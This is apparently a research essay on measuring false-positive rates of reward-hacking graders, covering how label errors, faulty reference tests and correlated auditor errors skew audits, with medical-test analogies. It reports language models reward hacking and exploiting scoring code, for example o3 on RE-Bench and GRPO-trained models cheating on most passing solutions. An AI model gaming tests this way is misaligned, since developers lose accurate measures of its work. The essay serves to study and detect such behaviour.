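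Tests of automated detectors measure a directly, because they count how many clean outputs the detector flags. In *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), six language models classified about 5,000 responses as hacked or clean. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged the fewest clean responses, at 2.2%, and GPT-5 Nano flagged the most, at 35%. If an auditor used one of these models to write the gold labels, a would be roughly that model's rate. Misses are usually more common. On MALT's reviewed runs, the best detectors METR tested missed 10% to 20% of problem runs when allowed to flag 5% of the benign ones.

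### How common hacks are without bait

In a 2025 report, METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to exploit and may have given them the idea.

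METR thinks it may have missed some hacks. On HCAST, it had another model flag suspicious runs and then reviewed those by hand. On RE-Bench, it started with runs that had implausibly high scores. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs from an older model, both found the same two hacks, the flagging model found two that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the flagging model missed. The manual review should have removed most false alarms, so the 0.7% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

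Figures from 2026 vary just as widely. The two from the first section were 0.05% for one kind of hack in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and 10.2% for bypasses on the very long tasks of SWE-Marathon. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a neutral prompt and found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 sessions. These studies count different behaviour in different settings, so we can't infer a trend from them.

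Small changes to a task can greatly alter how often a model hacks. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week replication in which o3 hacked in 10 out of 10 runs of a RE-Bench task, according to a model judge. After the experimenter added an instruction about the situation, it hacked in 3 out of 10. Training can change the rate too. After Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO, between 82% and 91% of its passing solutions were cheats. An audit on the first day of such a run would sample a very different mix of outputs from an audit at the end.

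Benchmarks that tempt agents to hack produce much higher rates. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier agents three kinds of prediction problem, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the training data contained near-copies of the test cases, so an agent could look up answers instead of predicting them. Two model judges classified 57.1% of runs as hacked on average, with rates from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

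Before designing these problems, the same team tried five agents on an existing automated-research setup with no planted shortcut. It saw no clear cheating in this small number of runs, even when it told agents that strong results were essential. The 57.1% therefore measures how often agents take an easy, planted shortcut, and would be a poor value for π in an ordinary training environment.

### Why balanced benchmarks hide the problem

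TRACE contains 268 hacked conversations and 249 clean ones. Quan and colleagues combined eleven datasets and added clean responses so that each type of hack had a similar number of clean examples. Balancing the data makes sense because a set of 500 outputs with 1% hacks would contain only five hacks. But a balanced set lacks the surplus of good outputs that, in the main example, raised the measured rate from 7% at 50% prevalence to 65%.

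A balanced test set also makes annotators look more reliable than they would be on real training data. If two people each independently mislabel 2% of good outputs and 2% of bad ones, they will agree on 96% of outputs, whatever share of them is bad. On a balanced set, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.92, which most researchers would consider excellent. When only 1% of outputs are bad, it falls to 0.32, because two people who call nearly everything good will agree most of the time by chance. A team that tested its annotators only on the balanced set would not learn that two thirds of their "bad" labels would be wrong in real training data, where bad outputs are this rare.

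BaitBench has a milder version of this. Its two judges had a kappa of 0.87 overall, but only 0.52 on the task where hacking was least common. The labels that agents had to predict in that task were random, so an honest agent could do no better than chance. The low kappa is due partly to rarity and partly to how hard the cases were to judge. Agents often read the test answers while experimenting, and the judges had to decide whether the final submission used them.

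However, an annotator's false-alarm rate may be lower on real training data than on a benchmark like TRACE. Deshpande and colleagues asked for clean conversations that were hard to tell from hacks, and most good outputs in training are more ordinary.

### Which audits would be swamped

The table below combines these figures for the grader in the main example, which passes 5% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones. Each row is an audit of 10,000 runs in which the auditor misses 10% of hacks. The prevalence and the label errors come from different studies, so the rows are plausible cases, not real audits.

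| Runs | Labels | π | a | Real false positives | Spurious false positives | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | Clear slips only, as in HackTrace | 0.7% | 0.3% | 3 | 28 | 34% |
| o3 on HCAST | Best detector in RH-Detect | 0.7% | 2.2% | 3 | 208 | 75% |
| o3 on RE-Bench | Best detector in RH-Detect | 30% | 2.2% | 135 | 146 | 10% |

Label errors swamp the real false positives in both HCAST audits. Real false positives would outnumber spurious ones only if the auditor mislabeled fewer than one good run in 3,000, and none of the labels in this section is known to be that accurate. On RE-Bench, the measured false-positive rate is twice the true one, and slightly more than half of the apparent false positives are spurious. A developer could still use that audit to distinguish this grader from one that passes a third of all hacks.

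How the auditor defines a hack can change these figures a lot. If the auditor also made the disputed calls in HackTrace, and we counted them as false alarms, a would be 1.0% and the measured rate in the first row would rise from 34% to 60%.

### Testing a claim of near-zero false positives

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, a grader for web agents. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, finds the screenshots relevant to each criterion, and then decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal. They report a false-positive rate near zero. On 140 runs labelled by in-house experts, the verifier passed 1% of the labelled failures. On 106 runs labelled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of them. Two older graders, WebJudge and WebVoyager, passed 22% and 45% of the labelled failures in the first set and 40% and 60% in the second.

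These figures make the human labels look much more certain than they are. Before seeing the verifier's verdicts, the outside annotators disagreed on 22 of the 106 runs, so the average annotator was wrong on at least 10%. A third person broke the ties. If the errors were independent, about 4% of the final labels would be wrong.

However, label errors that are independent of the verifier's verdicts can only make its false-positive rate look too high. In the second set they would barely inflate it, because most of the runs really were failures. The published rates imply about 89 labelled failures and 17 labelled successes. If 4% of labels were wrong, fewer than one of the 89 would be a mislabelled success, but the verifier passed about seven of them. Mislabelling could explain all seven only if the annotators had rejected about 10 of 27 successful runs. With 22 split verdicts that isn't impossible,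 but it would mean that the annotators applied a stricter standard than the verifier rather than making random errors.

The 1% false positive rate is harder to explain. The first set had about 59 labelled failures and 81 labelled successes, and the verifier passed 68% of the successes. Two successes mislabelled as failures would, on average, raise the measured rate above 2%. So either the in-house experts wrongly failed at most about one successful run, or they tended to make mistakes on the same runs as the verifier.

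Coincidence is a real possibility, because the experts labelled by the same principles the team built into the verifier. The lead developer also tuned the verifier against this set over 32 experiments, so its score there probably overstates its accuracy. With only 59 failures, a true false positive rate of 6% would be within the 95% confidence interval even if the verifier had passed none of them.

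The 8% from the second set is therefore the better guide to new runs. That figure is 7 out of 89, with a confidence interval from 4% to 15%, which is far below the rates of the older graders but not near zero. It was also measured on an agent that usually failed. Suppose the same verifier had an actual false-positive rate of 1% and graded an agent that failed only 1% of the time, with 4% of labels wrong in each direction. Its measured false-positive rate would be 55%.

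## When the gold label is a stronger test suite

For code, an auditor can replace human labels with a larger test suite. A program that passes the grader's few tests but fails the larger suite then counts as a false positive. Adding tests reduces label misses (m) because the suite can catch more bugs. But a program must pass every test to count as good, so each added test could also reject a correct program and raise a, the error that inflates the measured false-positive rate.

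Suppose each test wrongly rejects one correct program in 1,000, independently of the others. A suite of three tests would mislabel 0.3% of correct programs, and a suite of 100 would mislabel 9.5%.

### How a reference solution produces labels

MBPP is a collection of short Python problems, each with three tests. MBPP+, a version maintained by the project EvalPlus, has 35 times as many. The method comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, who first applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems:

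1. ChatGPT reads a problem's reference solution and suggests about 30 test inputs.
2. A script makes small changes to these, such as adding one to a number or dropping an item from a list, until it has about 1,000 more.
3. The script discards inputs that break the problem's conditions, such as a negative number where the problem requires a positive one.
4. The reference solution runs on each remaining input, and its output becomes the expected answer.

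The extra tests exposed many bugs, and GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. But the fourth step turns a bug in the reference solution into a wrong expected answer. When Liu and colleagues wrote their own reference solutions for HumanEval, they found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). One original solution treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets.

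MBPP+ has needed several repairs. EvalPlus removed 21 of its 399 tasks in April 2024 because they were broken, and told users to expect pass rates about 4 percentage points higher. crux-eval's *Eval Arena* then searched for tasks on which better models did worse than weaker ones. It inspected the ten most suspicious tasks in MBPP and MBPP+ by hand, and seven had a wrong answer, contradicted their own instructions or left out something important. EvalPlus corrected three more reference solutions in June 2024.

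### An audit of 2,821 disputed programs

In July 2026, a researcher measured how much the remaining errors in MBPP+ distort an audit. The researcher used GRPO to train a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP tasks, in five runs with different random seeds. The original MBPP tests served as the grader, and the extra MBPP+ tests supplied the gold labels. Five comparison runs used the extra tests as the grader instead, and the resulting models did about as well on new tasks as those from the first five runs.

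In the main runs, 2,821 programs earned a reward and then failed the extra tests. An ordinary audit would count all of them as false positives. The researcher checked each one against written rules and confirmed that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. Their errors were ordinary bugs, and a search for signs of hacking found none.

The audit put the remaining cases down to four other causes:

- Some extra tests have wrong expected answers and reject correct code.
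- Some inputs are invalid. One problem requires a whole number, but three of its tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for integers.
- Some problems leave room for differing conventions. One asks for the removal of names that start with a lowercase letter, but its reference solution also removes names with a capital after the first letter. Code that follows the instructions fails 38 of the 111 extra tests.
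- Some correct programs exceed a resource limit because they are too slow on very large inputs.

Problem 806 shows how a bug in the reference solution can produce a wrong expected answer. The task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution counts the capitals in the current run, then saves the count and resets it to zero at each lowercase letter. It overwrites the saved count even when that count is larger than the new one. Given "Aaa", it saves 1 at the first lowercase letter and replaces it with 0 at the second, so the expected answer is 0 although the correct answer is 1.

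Of the 102 extra tests for this problem, 48 have wrong expected answers because of this bug, so every correct program fails them. The researcher did not count programs as wrong if they failed only those tests. Five other programs also failed valid tests, so the researcher still counted them as wrong.

### How the confirmed share fell

The researcher originally planned to check only a sample, but decided to audit every case because of the results of two preliminary checks. The first was a blind review of 24 apparent false positives, which the researcher discarded because 8 of the verdicts depended on quirks of the test suites. The second covered 20 programs that the rules already classed as wrong, and the evidence overturned 6 of those classifications. All the programs in both checks came from five tasks with many apparent false positives, so the results can't be used to estimate an overall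 error rate.

The rules for that audit also went through several versions. Of the 2,821 programs, the number confirmed as wrong fell from 1,942 (68.84%) under the first version to 1,690 (59.91%) under a later one and 1,342 (47.57%) under the final one. Each new rule could only remove programs from this count. The researcher considers the final figure more trustworthy because the revisions worked against the claim that the grader was rewarding real bugs.

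That guards well against exaggeration, but it doesn't show that no more revisions were needed. The later drop of 348 programs was larger than the earlier drop of 252, so another round might have excused more. A procedure that can only excuse programs also can't correct a rule that excuses too many.

The researcher repeated the experiment with two other small models. The audit confirmed 45.37% of the disputed programs from deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and 62.78% of those from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The Llama figure may be higher partly because its audit was less thorough, as the researcher acknowledges. Both replications also used the same 250 tasks, and therefore the same faulty tests.

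### From 15% of rewarded programs to 7%

To calculate how this affects q, the bad share of rewarded outputs, we need the right denominator. The researcher reports that 8.82% of rewarded programs are false positives, but also gives averages between 14.5% and 15.2% for what should be the same quantity.

The other published rates explain the difference. The comparison runs rewarded 50.42% of their programs, and the main runs rewarded 8.37 percentage points more, or 58.79%. In the main runs, 49.97% of all programs passed both suites, which leaves 8.82% that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The 8.82% is therefore a share of all 32,000 programs, including unrewarded ones. Dividing it by 58.79% shows that 15.0% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests.

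The researcher writes that 82.4% of rewarded programs pass the extra tests, which would put the false-positive share at 17.6%, but that doesn't match the counts. Another figure, 15.3%, covers programs the model wrote before training, so it has yet another denominator.

The table applies the same calculation to all three models.

| Model | Rewarded but failed extra tests | Confirmed wrong | Measured q | Corrected q |
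|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 2,821 | 1,342 | 15.0% | 7.1% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 2,151 | 976 | 15.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,176 | 1,366 | 16.1% | 10.1% |

For the Qwen model, the 95% interval for the confirmed share runs from 36.4% to 60.5%, which puts the corrected q between 5.5% and 9.1%.

We can also estimate the false-positive rate, f, if we assume that every program that failed the original tests was wrong, though nobody audited those programs. About 16,000 programs failed at least one suite, and the grader had passed 2,821 of them, so the measured rate is 17.6%. Counting the 1,479 unconfirmed cases as correct programs lowers it to 9.2%.

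Bad programs were common here, at about 45% of the total, so the large error comes mostly from the labels. If all the unconfirmed cases were good programs, the extra tests mislabelled about 8.5% of the good programs that the grader passed, roughly four times the rate in the main example. If only 1% of programs were bad, the same rates would give about 840 spurious false positives and 9 real ones in an audit of 10,000 programs, provided the grader passed nearly every good program.

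### Running a new test on a known-good solution

Auditors can catch some of these errors with little effort by running each new test on a solution they already know is correct. If the solution fails, the test would have produced a label false alarm, and the auditor can discard the test before using it to label anything else.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many tests this check removes. Rajan first had a language model write incorrect patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from public code projects. At least one incorrect patch passed the existing tests on 14 of 49 tasks. A model then wrote new tests to block such patches on 11 tasks that needed repair.

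At first, another language model judged whether each new test would work, and it approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks. Rajan then ran the tests from 8 of its 24 approvals. The reference solution should pass a useful test, and the incorrect patch should fail it. Only one of the eight tests met both conditions. The reference solution failed six of them, and the last couldn't run because of how the project organised its tests.

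The judge had reasoned about what each test was meant to check and missed that the test itself was faulty. One test was for a function in the Django web framework that converts special characters into HTML codes, but it expected the function to do the reverse. Another gave a function two values for the same argument, which caused an error before the test could check anything.

Rajan repeated the repair process with the check in place. For each new test, a script added it to the project's test file, applied the reference solution and ran that test alone. Only tests that the solution passed went on to the judge, and the model wrote replacements for those it failed. Of 111 tests, the reference solution failed 65, passed 40 and gave no clear result on 6, so it failed 61.9% of the 105 tests with clear results. Rajan also attributes the figure of 65 out of 105 to the earlier run without the check,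 but the model wrote only 87 tests in that run, so the figure must belong to the later one.

The 61.9% is a share of tests, so we can't use it as the value of a, which is a share of good outputs and can be larger or smaller. If a single faulty test rejects every correct patch for a task, a is 100% on that task, however many of the other tests are sound. All outputs for the task are then labeled "bad", and the measured false-positive rate is the share of outputs that the grader passes.

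With the check and replacement tests, the process repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. But a useful test must also fail the incorrect patch, and the check doesn't cover this, so the 9 of 11 figure still relies partly on the language model's judgment. Rajan could have run each test on the incorrect patch too, as in the review of the eight approvals.

A test can also reject correct code even though the reference solution passes it. In MBPP+, the reference solution supplies the expected answers, so it passes its own tests even when it is wrong. The check would have missed both the bug in problem 806 and the rule about capitals in names, which the reference solution follows. To find such errors, an auditor can write a second solution and compare the two solutions' outputs, as Liu and colleagues did for HumanEval, or have a person compare the tests with the instructions.

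OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the second kind, covering SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark, while a parallel review with AI agents found 27.4% broken. Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected many working solutions. Tests taken from a real code change are prone to this because developers wrote them to check that change, not every valid alternative.

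OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That figure also includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which cause label misses, so it isn't an estimate of label false alarms.

### Errors that repeat on the same tasks

In practice, faults cluster, although the calculation with 100 tests at the start of this section assumed they were spread evenly. On problem 806, nearly half of the extra tests are wrong for the same reason. In Rajan's experiment, six tests for one task failed because they all referred to a piece of code incorrectly.

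As a result, the 2,821 disputed programs contain much less information than the same number of independent programs would. If they were independent, the 95% interval around 47.57% would run from about 45.7% to 49.4%. The researcher's interval of 36.4% to 60.5% is more than six times as wide because it treats programs from the same task as a cluster. The audit is about as informative as an audit of 66 independent programs. The intervals for the two replications are only two to four percentage points wide, but they measure variation between training runs on the same tasks, not how much the result depends on the choice of tasks.

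The confirmed share also depends on how the auditor averages the results. It is 47.57% when every program counts equally, but 80.8% when every task does. So on most tasks the larger suite was usually right to reject the program, and a few tasks with many disputed programs supplied most of the spurious false positives. The 8.5% label false-alarm rate is an average over many tasks where the rate is close to zero and a few where it is very high, so another set of 250 tasks could have a quite different average.

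If every program fails the same test, the test may be wrong, or the model may be making the same mistake each time. The researcher saw the second case when all five training runs adopted the same wrong convention on a task. Sampling more programs from that task would only repeat the disagreement, without showing which side was at fault.

The audit also examined only programs on which the two suites disagreed in one direction, so it couldn't find wrong programs that passed both.

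## Label errors that depend on the grader's verdict

When a wrong program passes both the grader's tests and the auditor's larger suite, the auditor mislabels it as correct. Each such error removes a real false positive from the count and makes the grader look better than it is. The mixture formula doesn't account for this effect because it assumes that the auditor mislabels outputs at the same rate whether the grader passed or failed them. Without that assumption, label errors can push the measured false-positive rate in either direction.

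### The four-rate formula

We can split each label error rate in two, using a subscript for the reward that the grader gave (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail):

- a₁ is the share of good outputs labelled bad, among those the grader passed
- a₀ is the same share among those it failed
- m₁ is the share of bad outputs labelled good, among those the grader passed
- m₀ is the same share among those it failed

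As a share of everything in the audit, the outputs that are labelled bad and that the grader passed come to

πf(1 − m₁) + (1 − π)t·a₁

and the ones labelled bad that it failed come to

π(1 − f)(1 − m₀) + (1 − π)(1 − t)a₀

The algebra is easier with odds than with rates. The odds of a pass are the number of passes divided by the number of fails, so a false-positive rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Dividing the first expression by the second gives

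measured odds = [πf(1 − m₁) + (1 − π)t·a₁] ÷ [π(1 − f)(1 − m₀) + (1 − π)(1 − t)a₀]

and the measured false-positive rate is odds ÷ (1 + odds). If a₁ equals a₀ and m₁ equals m₀, the result is the same as the mixture formula.

Each of the four rates appears only once, so we can see directly whether it raises or lowers the estimate. The last column of this table shows the result for the main example when the measured rate is 5% and the labels are perfect except for a single error.

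| Label error | Outputs it can affect | Effect on the "bad" pile | Measured rate after one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss on a hack that passed | 5 | Removes a pass | 4.04% |
| Miss on a hack that failed | 95 | Removes a fail | 5.05% |
| False alarm on a good output that passed | 9,405 | Adds a pass | 5.94% |
| False alarm on a good output that failed | 495 | Adds a fail | 4.95% |

An error on a passed output moves the estimate about 19 times as far as an error on a failed one, because the pile contains only 5 passes and 95 fails. Almost all the passed outputs are good, and false alarms on good outputs raise the estimate. The estimate can be too low only if the auditor makes very few of these false alarms.

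### Two ways to report too low a rate

Suppose the auditors never label a good output as bad, but they miss 80% of the hacks that got past the grader and only 5% of the hacks it caught. The first rate may be higher because the same disguise works on both the grader and the auditors.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Missed by the auditors | 4 | 4.75 | 8.75 |
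| Labelled bad | 1 | 90.25 | 91.25 |

The measured false-positive rate is 1 ÷ 91.25, or about 1.1%, but the true rate is 5%. The overall miss rate is only 8.75%, and if those misses had been spread evenly across the grader's verdicts, the measured rate would still average 5%.

The counts are averages over many audits of this kind. If the auditors miss each hack independently, in about a third of such audits they will miss all five successful hacks and report a rate of zero. In a larger audit, the reported rate would settle near 1.1%, not 5%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* makes the general point that systematic errors, unlike random ones, would remain in an infinitely large study.

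When there are no false alarms, the formula reduces to

measured odds = true odds × (1 − m₁) ÷ (1 − m₀)

So the measured rate is too low when auditors miss a larger share of the hacks that passed than of the hacks that failed, and too high in the opposite case. Auditors who caught all five successful hacks but missed half of the other 95 would report 5 ÷ 52.5, or 9.5%.

False alarms can also make the rate too low if they fall on good outputs that the grader failed. The auditors might catch every hack but make 198 false alarms, as in the main example, with all 198 on the 495 good outputs that the grader failed. This could happen if an auditor tends to accept the grader's fails.

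| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad, labelled bad | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Truly good, labelled bad | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| All labelled bad | 5 | 293 | 298 |

The measured false-positive rate is 5 ÷ 298, or 1.7%. It would have been 65% if the same 198 false alarms had been spread evenly over all good outputs. The overall false-alarm rate is 2% in both cases, so an auditor who knew only that figure could not tell which result to expect. The measured true-positive rate also improves, from 95% to 97%, because the auditors counted 198 of the grader's wrongful fails as correct.

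This pattern requires an error rate as high as 40% on the good outputs that failed (198 out of 495). If the auditors mislabelled only 2% of them, and none of the good outputs that passed, they would add ten failed outputs to those labelled bad and report 4.5%. Even if they labelled all 495 as bad, these false alarms would lower the estimate only to 5 ÷ 595, or 0.84%, whereas labelling successful hacks as good can lower it to zero.

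### When false alarms make the rate too low

Most auditors will make some false alarms on both passed and failed outputs. To find out when the failed ones win, assume that misses are equally common in both groups (m₁ = m₀ = m). The measured rate is too low if the measured odds are below the true odds, f ÷ (1 − f). Multiplying out both sides gives

(1 − f)[πf(1 − m) + (1 − π)t·a₁] < f[π(1 − f)(1 − m) + (1 − π)(1 − t)a₀]

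The terms for truly bad outputs are the same on both sides, so they cancel and take m with them. The factor (1 − π) then cancels too, which leaves

a₀ ÷ a₁ > [t ÷ (1 − t)] × [(1 − f) ÷ f]

The right-hand side is the grader's diagnostic odds ratio, a standard measure of how well a medical test separates two groups. It equals the odds that a good output passes divided by the odds that a bad one passes. In the main example it is 19 × 19 = 361, so the auditors would have to mislabel good outputs more than 361 times as often when the grader failed them as when it passed them.

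That is a demanding condition. The grader passes 5% of real hacks, so false alarms lower the measured rate only if it passed fewer than 5% of the outputs they wrongly flag. But the grader passes 95% of good outputs, so the wrongly flagged ones would have to be a very unrepresentative sample of good outputs.

Since a₀ cannot exceed 100%, a₁ must be below 1 in 361, or 0.28%. That allows at most 26 false alarms on the 9,405 good outputs that passed. With 27, the measured rate would be above 5% even if the auditors labelled every failed output as bad.

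The condition depends heavily on how good the grader is, but not on prevalence. For a grader that passes 99% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, the ratio is 9,801. For one that passes 70% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, it is only 5.4, and an auditor who leaned moderately towards that grader's verdicts could make it look better than it is. Many medical tests have ratios between these two. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reports ratios between 11 and 191 for six kinds of typhoid test, judged against blood culture.

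### The condition for q

The bad share of rewarded outputs, q, depends only on outputs the grader passed, so label errors on failed outputs don't affect it. The earlier formula for q still holds with a₁ and m₁ in place of a and m, so the measured q is too low only if the true q is above a₁ ÷ (a₁ + m₁). In other words, among passed outputs, the auditors must label more bad ones as good than good ones as bad.

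In the main example, only five of the 9,410 passed outputs are bad. If the auditors wrongly label at least five of the other 9,405 as bad, the estimate of q cannot be too low, even if they miss all five bad ones.

The two reversals above affect the estimate of q differently. When the auditors miss 80% of the successful hacks, q appears to be 0.01% instead of 0.05%, so the estimates of q and f are both about a fifth of their true values. When all the false alarms are on failed outputs, the estimate of q is exactly right, although the estimate of f is a third of its true value.

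The two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose there are no misses, and the auditors mislabel 0.1% of the good outputs that passed and half of those that failed. The second rate is 500 times the first, which is above 361, so the measured false-positive rate falls slightly, to 4.0%. But the roughly nine false alarms on passed outputs nearly triple the measured q, from 0.05% to 0.15%.

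### How false alarms hide missed hacks

If the earlier auditors, who miss 80% of successful hacks and 5% of the others, also mislabel 2% of good outputs at random, the 1.1% from before becomes 65%. The next table compares them with other auditors who have the same 2% false-alarm rate.

| Auditors | Successful hacks found | False alarms on passed outputs | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every hack | 5 | 188 | 64.8% |
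| Miss 2% of all hacks | 4.9 | 188 | 65.2% |
| Miss 80% of successful hacks, 5% of others | 1 | 188 | 65.4% |
| Miss every successful hack, no others | 0 | 188 | 64.2% |

The four results are within 1.2 percentage points of each other, which is less than the sampling noise with about 300 outputs labelled bad. The auditors in the third row even report a slightly higher rate than those in the first. The grader passes one hack in twenty, and the auditors in the last row caught none of the hacks it passed, but a developer who saw 65% might conclude that the grader was terrible and that the auditors were good at finding its mistakes.

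It takes very few false alarms to hide the missed hacks. If the false-alarm rate a is the same for passed and failed outputs, the measured rate is too low only when

a < [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [f(1 − f) ÷ (t − f)] × (m₁ − m₀)

With miss rates of 80% and 5%, the limit is 0.04%. Four false alarms among the 9,900 good outputs would bring the measured rate back to 5%, so the auditors would report the right answer only because their errors cancelled out.

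Auditors who correct only the good outputs they mislabelled as bad can end up with an estimate that is too low. Suppose the auditors in the third row doubt their 65%, carefully re-read the 189 apparent false positives, and relabel the 188 that were good outputs. That would leave one pass and about 100 fails among the outputs labelled bad, so they would report a rate of 1%. Their first estimate was 13 times the true rate of about 5%, and the second is a fifth of it. Re-reading would not reveal the remaining error, because the four missed hacks are among the passed outputs that they labelled good and did not read again.

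### Correlated errors in medicine

Medical researchers usually describe this problem as a correlation between the errors of the new test and the reference test. In a grader audit, positively correlated errors mean the auditor misses hacks more often when the grader passed them (m₁ > m₀), or falsely flags good outputs more often when the grader failed them (a₀ > a₁). Both lower the measured false-positive rate, which in medical terms raises the apparent sensitivity.

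In the notation used here, the extra term that Subtil and colleagues derived for correlated errors lowers the measured false-positive rate by

[πf(1 − f)(m₁ − m₀) + (1 − π)t(1 − t)(a₀ − a₁)] ÷ share of outputs labelled bad

The first part covers bad outputs and the second covers good ones, and each is multiplied by how common those outputs are. When bad outputs are rare, even a strong correlation among them has little effect on an audit with many false alarms. For the auditors who missed 80% of successful hacks and had a 2% false alarm rate, the correlation lowers the measured rate by only 1.2 points, from 66.6% to 65.4%. When all 198 false alarms fell on failed outputs, the correlation lowered the rate by 63 points.

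Subtil and colleagues also consider negative correlation, which many authors ignore as biologically implausible. It could arise if two tests detect different groups of patients. If a grader and an auditor each tended to catch the hacks the other missed, their errors would be negatively correlated, and the audit would exaggerate the grader's false-positive rate.

#### Missed cases of whooping cough and typhoid

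Kohn and colleagues describe a real case of positive correlation. Researchers tested for whooping cough in 212 patients with severe coughing fits, using a blood antibody test, a bacterial culture and PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA. They concluded that 27 patients had the disease. PCR detected 10 of these, so its sensitivity was 37%. Culture detected only 8, and PCR was positive for 5 of those 8. If the researchers had used culture as the reference, they would have reported a sensitivity of 62.5% for PCR.

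In terms of the four-rate formula, culture missed 14 of the 17 patients whom PCR also missed (82%) and 5 of the 10 whom PCR detected (50%). The study assumed that neither test made false alarms, so these misses account for the whole difference. But the numbers are small. If the two tests' misses were unrelated, at least five of the eight patients with positive cultures would still have had positive PCR results about 9% of the time. The example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence that the errors were correlated.

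Storey and colleagues constructed a similar example for typhoid, using invented patients but a realistic reference test, blood culture, which detects about half of typhoid cases and gives essentially no false positives. They assumed a new test with a true sensitivity of 80%. Measured against culture, its sensitivity would correctly appear to be 80% if the two tests' errors were independent, but 96% if the errors had a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

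The steps are easy to follow with 200 infected patients:

1. Culture detects 100 of them and misses 100.
2. The new test detects 160 altogether. Because of the correlation, these include 96 of the patients whom culture detected and 64 of those it missed.
3. The researchers see only the first group as infected, so they count 96 successes out of 100.

The new test misses 40 of the 200 patients, but the study would reveal only four of those misses. The equivalent for a grader is a false-positive rate of 20% that appears to be 4%.

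Storey and colleagues also compared the new test with another imaginary reference that was right 85% of the time for both infected and uninfected patients. They assumed that 20% of patients had typhoid.

| Reference test | Correlation of errors | Apparent sensitivity (true value 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture, no false alarms | 0 | 80% |
| Blood culture, no false alarms | 0.4 | 96% |
| Second reference, 15% false alarms | 0 | 51% |
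| Second reference, 15% false alarms | 0.4 | 67% |
| Second reference, 15% false alarms | 0.7 | 79% |

A correlation of 0.4 added 16 points to each comparison, but the second started 29 points too low. The two effects nearly cancelled only at a correlation of 0.7. An auditor who knew that the errors were positively correlated would therefore not know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

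#### Why the direction changes with prevalence

*Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* (Walter, Macaskill and colleagues, 2012) argues that positively correlated errors can make a test look worse than it is, contrary to the common view that they always make it look better. In its example, a new test and a reference test each had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and their errors were moderately correlated. The new test's apparent sensitivity was too low when the disease was rare and too high when it was common. The reverse was true for specificity.

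We can reproduce this by setting the correlation to 0.4. The new test is then positive for 88% of the sick patients whom the reference correctly labels sick, compared with 80% without the correlation. It is also positive for 52% of the healthy patients whom the reference wrongly labels sick, compared with 20%.

If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, the reference labels 80 sick patients and 180 healthy ones as sick. The new test is positive for about 70 of those 80 sick patients and 94 of the 180 healthy ones, so its apparent sensitivity is 164 ÷ 260, or 63%. If 900 are sick instead, the reference labels 720 sick patients and 20 healthy ones as sick, and the apparent sensitivity is 87%. The apparent sensitivity changes from too low to too high at a prevalence of about 47%.

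When the disease is rare, most of the patients labelled sick are healthy, so the correlation among healthy patients matters most. That correlation raised the new test's positive rate among healthy patients labelled sick from 20% to 52%. For the apparent sensitivity to be right, the rate would have to reach 80%, which would take a correlation of about 0.75. Likewise, in an audit of rare hacks, some tendency for the auditor and the grader to make the same mistakes will usually reduce the overstatement without reversing it.

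Foody found that correlated errors made the classifier look better at every prevalence, but those simulations used an extreme form of correlation, in which the classifier repeated every error in the reference labels. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases and 10% label errors, the classifier would then flag all 90 negative cases that the reference wrongly labels positive. Its apparent recall would be 170 ÷ 180, or 94%, instead of the 50% found with independent errors. For a grader, a false-positive rate of 20% would appear to be 6%.

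#### How much correlation is too much

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, points out that Valenstein warned about "highly correlated" errors in an influential 1990 paper without defining the term. Obradović proposes defining it as a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference test is wrong about a patient, the new test is more likely than not to be wrong as well.

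For rare errors, a much weaker link can greatly distort the measured rate. In the first reversal above, the auditors missed 8.75 hacks on average, of which the grader had passed 4, or 46%. That share doesn't count as a tendency to wrongly agree under Obradović's definition, but it is about nine times what we would expect by chance, because the grader passes only 5% of hacks overall. The measured rate was about a fifth of the true one.

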